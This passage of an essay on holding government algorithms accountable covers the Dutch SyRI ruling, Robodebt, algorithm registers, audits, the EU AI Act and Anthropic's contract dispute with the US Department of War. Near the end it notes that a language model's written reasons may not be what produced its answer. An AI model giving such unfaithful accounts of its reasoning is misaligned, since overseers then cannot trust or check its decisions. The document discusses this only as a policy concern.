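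Niu accepts that a well-run administration may make fewer mistakes, and that no one can tell from public records whether it is doing so or hiding them. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal happened in highly digital countries and ran for years before the public understood them. These cases show that the harm can go unnoticed for a long time, but not that it would have come to light sooner in an office working on paper.

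### The SyRI judgment

Dutch authorities used SyRI (System Risk Indication) in poorer neighbourhoods to flag people for fraud investigations. It could combine up to 17 categories of data, including tax, debt, housing and benefit records. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued. Dutch law let organisations bring the case in the public interest, so nobody had to prove that the system had harmed them personally, as American privacy plaintiffs must. The government refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

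In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that governments could use new technology for it. But they could not check whether SyRI was accurate or whether it discriminated. The people it flagged could not check either, and no one had to tell them they had been flagged. The secrecy that had protected the system from scrutiny was therefore a reason the court ruled against it. The government did not appeal.

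The SyRI ruling applied to one statute. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed another, which lets groups of public bodies pool and analyse data on serious crime and fraud. Opponents call it "Super SyRI". Courts can also weaken accountability. Until October 2019 the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the tax office's practice of reclaiming a whole year's childcare benefit over a small shortfall, so parents who appealed usually lost.

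### Ombudsmen, registers and audits

In August 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman reported that the tax authority had treated 232 families unfairly over childcare benefits, and recommended an apology and compensation. The office could not compel either, and more than two years passed before the first payments. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt the same year and mainly recommended improvements. Ministers cited its report in defence of the scheme, and the royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office. Estonia's Chancellor of Justice had more effect in a case about bank statements, partly because the government acted on her findings within weeks.

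Public registers of algorithms are a cheaper remedy. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and the Dutch government followed with a national one in 2022. A register helps only if officials fill it in. Britain made its version compulsory for central departments in early 2024, but a parliamentary committee counted only 33 entries in January 2025. American agencies have reported far more, with 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact" (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Journalists and lawyers can use an entry to learn which system to ask about, but they can seldom learn from it how often the system is wrong.

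Auditors need access to the system itself to find that out. Rotterdam's audit office examined the city's welfare fraud model and warned in 2021 that it could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and tested it on made-up profiles. They found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking Dutch poorly raised a person's risk score. Amnesty International planned to test Posidex's software the same way but could not because of the cost of access.

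Auditors usually check what went into a decision. Niu argues that they should also see what the software left out. In a benefits case, the system would list the records it found, the ones it excluded and the reason for each exclusion. The excluded records might include Novak's employment contract with the hospital.

### Telling the person affected

Notice is the simplest remedy, and most others depend on it, since people can't appeal against something they don't know about. Romania's tax agency passed self-employed people's declared incomes to the national health insurer, which then demanded arrears. Smaranda Bara and others objected that no one had told them about the transfer. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that public bodies may not exchange personal data without informing the people it describes, unless a law properly provides for an exception.

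Even when officials give notice, it can omit what people need to know. A letter saying that an office has consulted "other government records" would not help Novak, who needs to know that the record was a wage report from a particular warehouse. Estonia's Data Tracker is more useful because it shows which office looked at a person's records and when, but it can't show links that a contractor has made between records.

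### The EU's rules for benefits software

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes as high-risk any AI system that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers must test these systems for bias, keep logs and design them so a person can intervene. Public bodies must assess the effects on people's rights before using one, tell claimants that it is used in decisions about them, and explain its role in a harmful decision if asked.

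None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Until December 2027, claimants must rely mainly on data protection law.

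The act also has gaps that matter for population records. It doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably excludes income averaging like Robodebt's and plain database lookups. It also exempts national security uses. Developers can argue that a system isn't high-risk because it does only a narrow preparatory task, unless it profiles people. They must still register such a system in an EU database, but the 2026 changes reduced the information they have to supply, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

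### Limits set by the supplier

When a government buys AI, the contract may also limit how it can use it. Anthropic, an American AI company, prohibited the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The department wanted those limits relaxed, and Anthropic refused. In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, shutting it out of military contracts.

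The courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, who had dissented in favour of the SAVE system three weeks earlier, wrote for the majority. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation already under way. He concluded that the department could reasonably doubt that Claude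 would work when needed. In his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. CCIA, a technology industry association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might count as a supply chain risk.

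Neither ruling decides whether the department may use AI for domestic surveillance. A supplier's refusal can delay that use or make it more expensive, but the government can switch to another company or run a freely available model on its own computers. Anthropic is also unelected, and people who welcome its limits might object if a supplier refused to let its software find unclaimed pensions. Contract terms are a weak substitute for a statute, though the dispute over them did bring the question of surveillance into open court.

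### Is software easier to inspect than a clerk?

Telangana's officials defended their software as less open to corruption than home visits. A stronger general argument for software is that it is easier to test for bias. Anyone with access to a model can rerun 10,000 cases in minutes with the applicants' nationalities changed, which no clerk could do. Reporters were able to measure how much each trait mattered in Rotterdam's biased model, but the caseworkers whose past decisions supplied its training data never faced such a test.

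Caputo extends the argument to the whole of government. He wants a "scrutable" state that outsiders can understand, and describes this as the reverse of Scott's legible population. American officials recently took three years to change one limit on air pollution, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page introduction to the rule. Few judges or citizens can check that much material, but language models could help them find the assumptions behind a decision.

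Caputo proposes three legal changes. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An update large enough to change how a rule works in practice would need the same procedure as changing the rule. Courts would defer to agencies based on whether they had audited their systems against set standards, rather than on their expertise. Caputo thinks existing technology could support these changes, given testing and safeguards, but considers using AI to check whether decisions are correct more speculative.

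Engin and colleagues object that a regulator can demand transparency and still be unable to tell whether it has received it. Language models make this harder, because the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. An agency and its overseer might also use the same company's model and miss the same mistakes. Caputo's plan would do little for systems that the law exempts from review.

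Both sides have a point, and which one is right depends largely on who can read the logs. In Novak's case, a good log would record which wage report reached his file, how strong the match was and who set the threshold, which is more than a clerk would remember four months later. But he would still need someone outside the agency with the right to read that log and the power to make the contractor delete the link.
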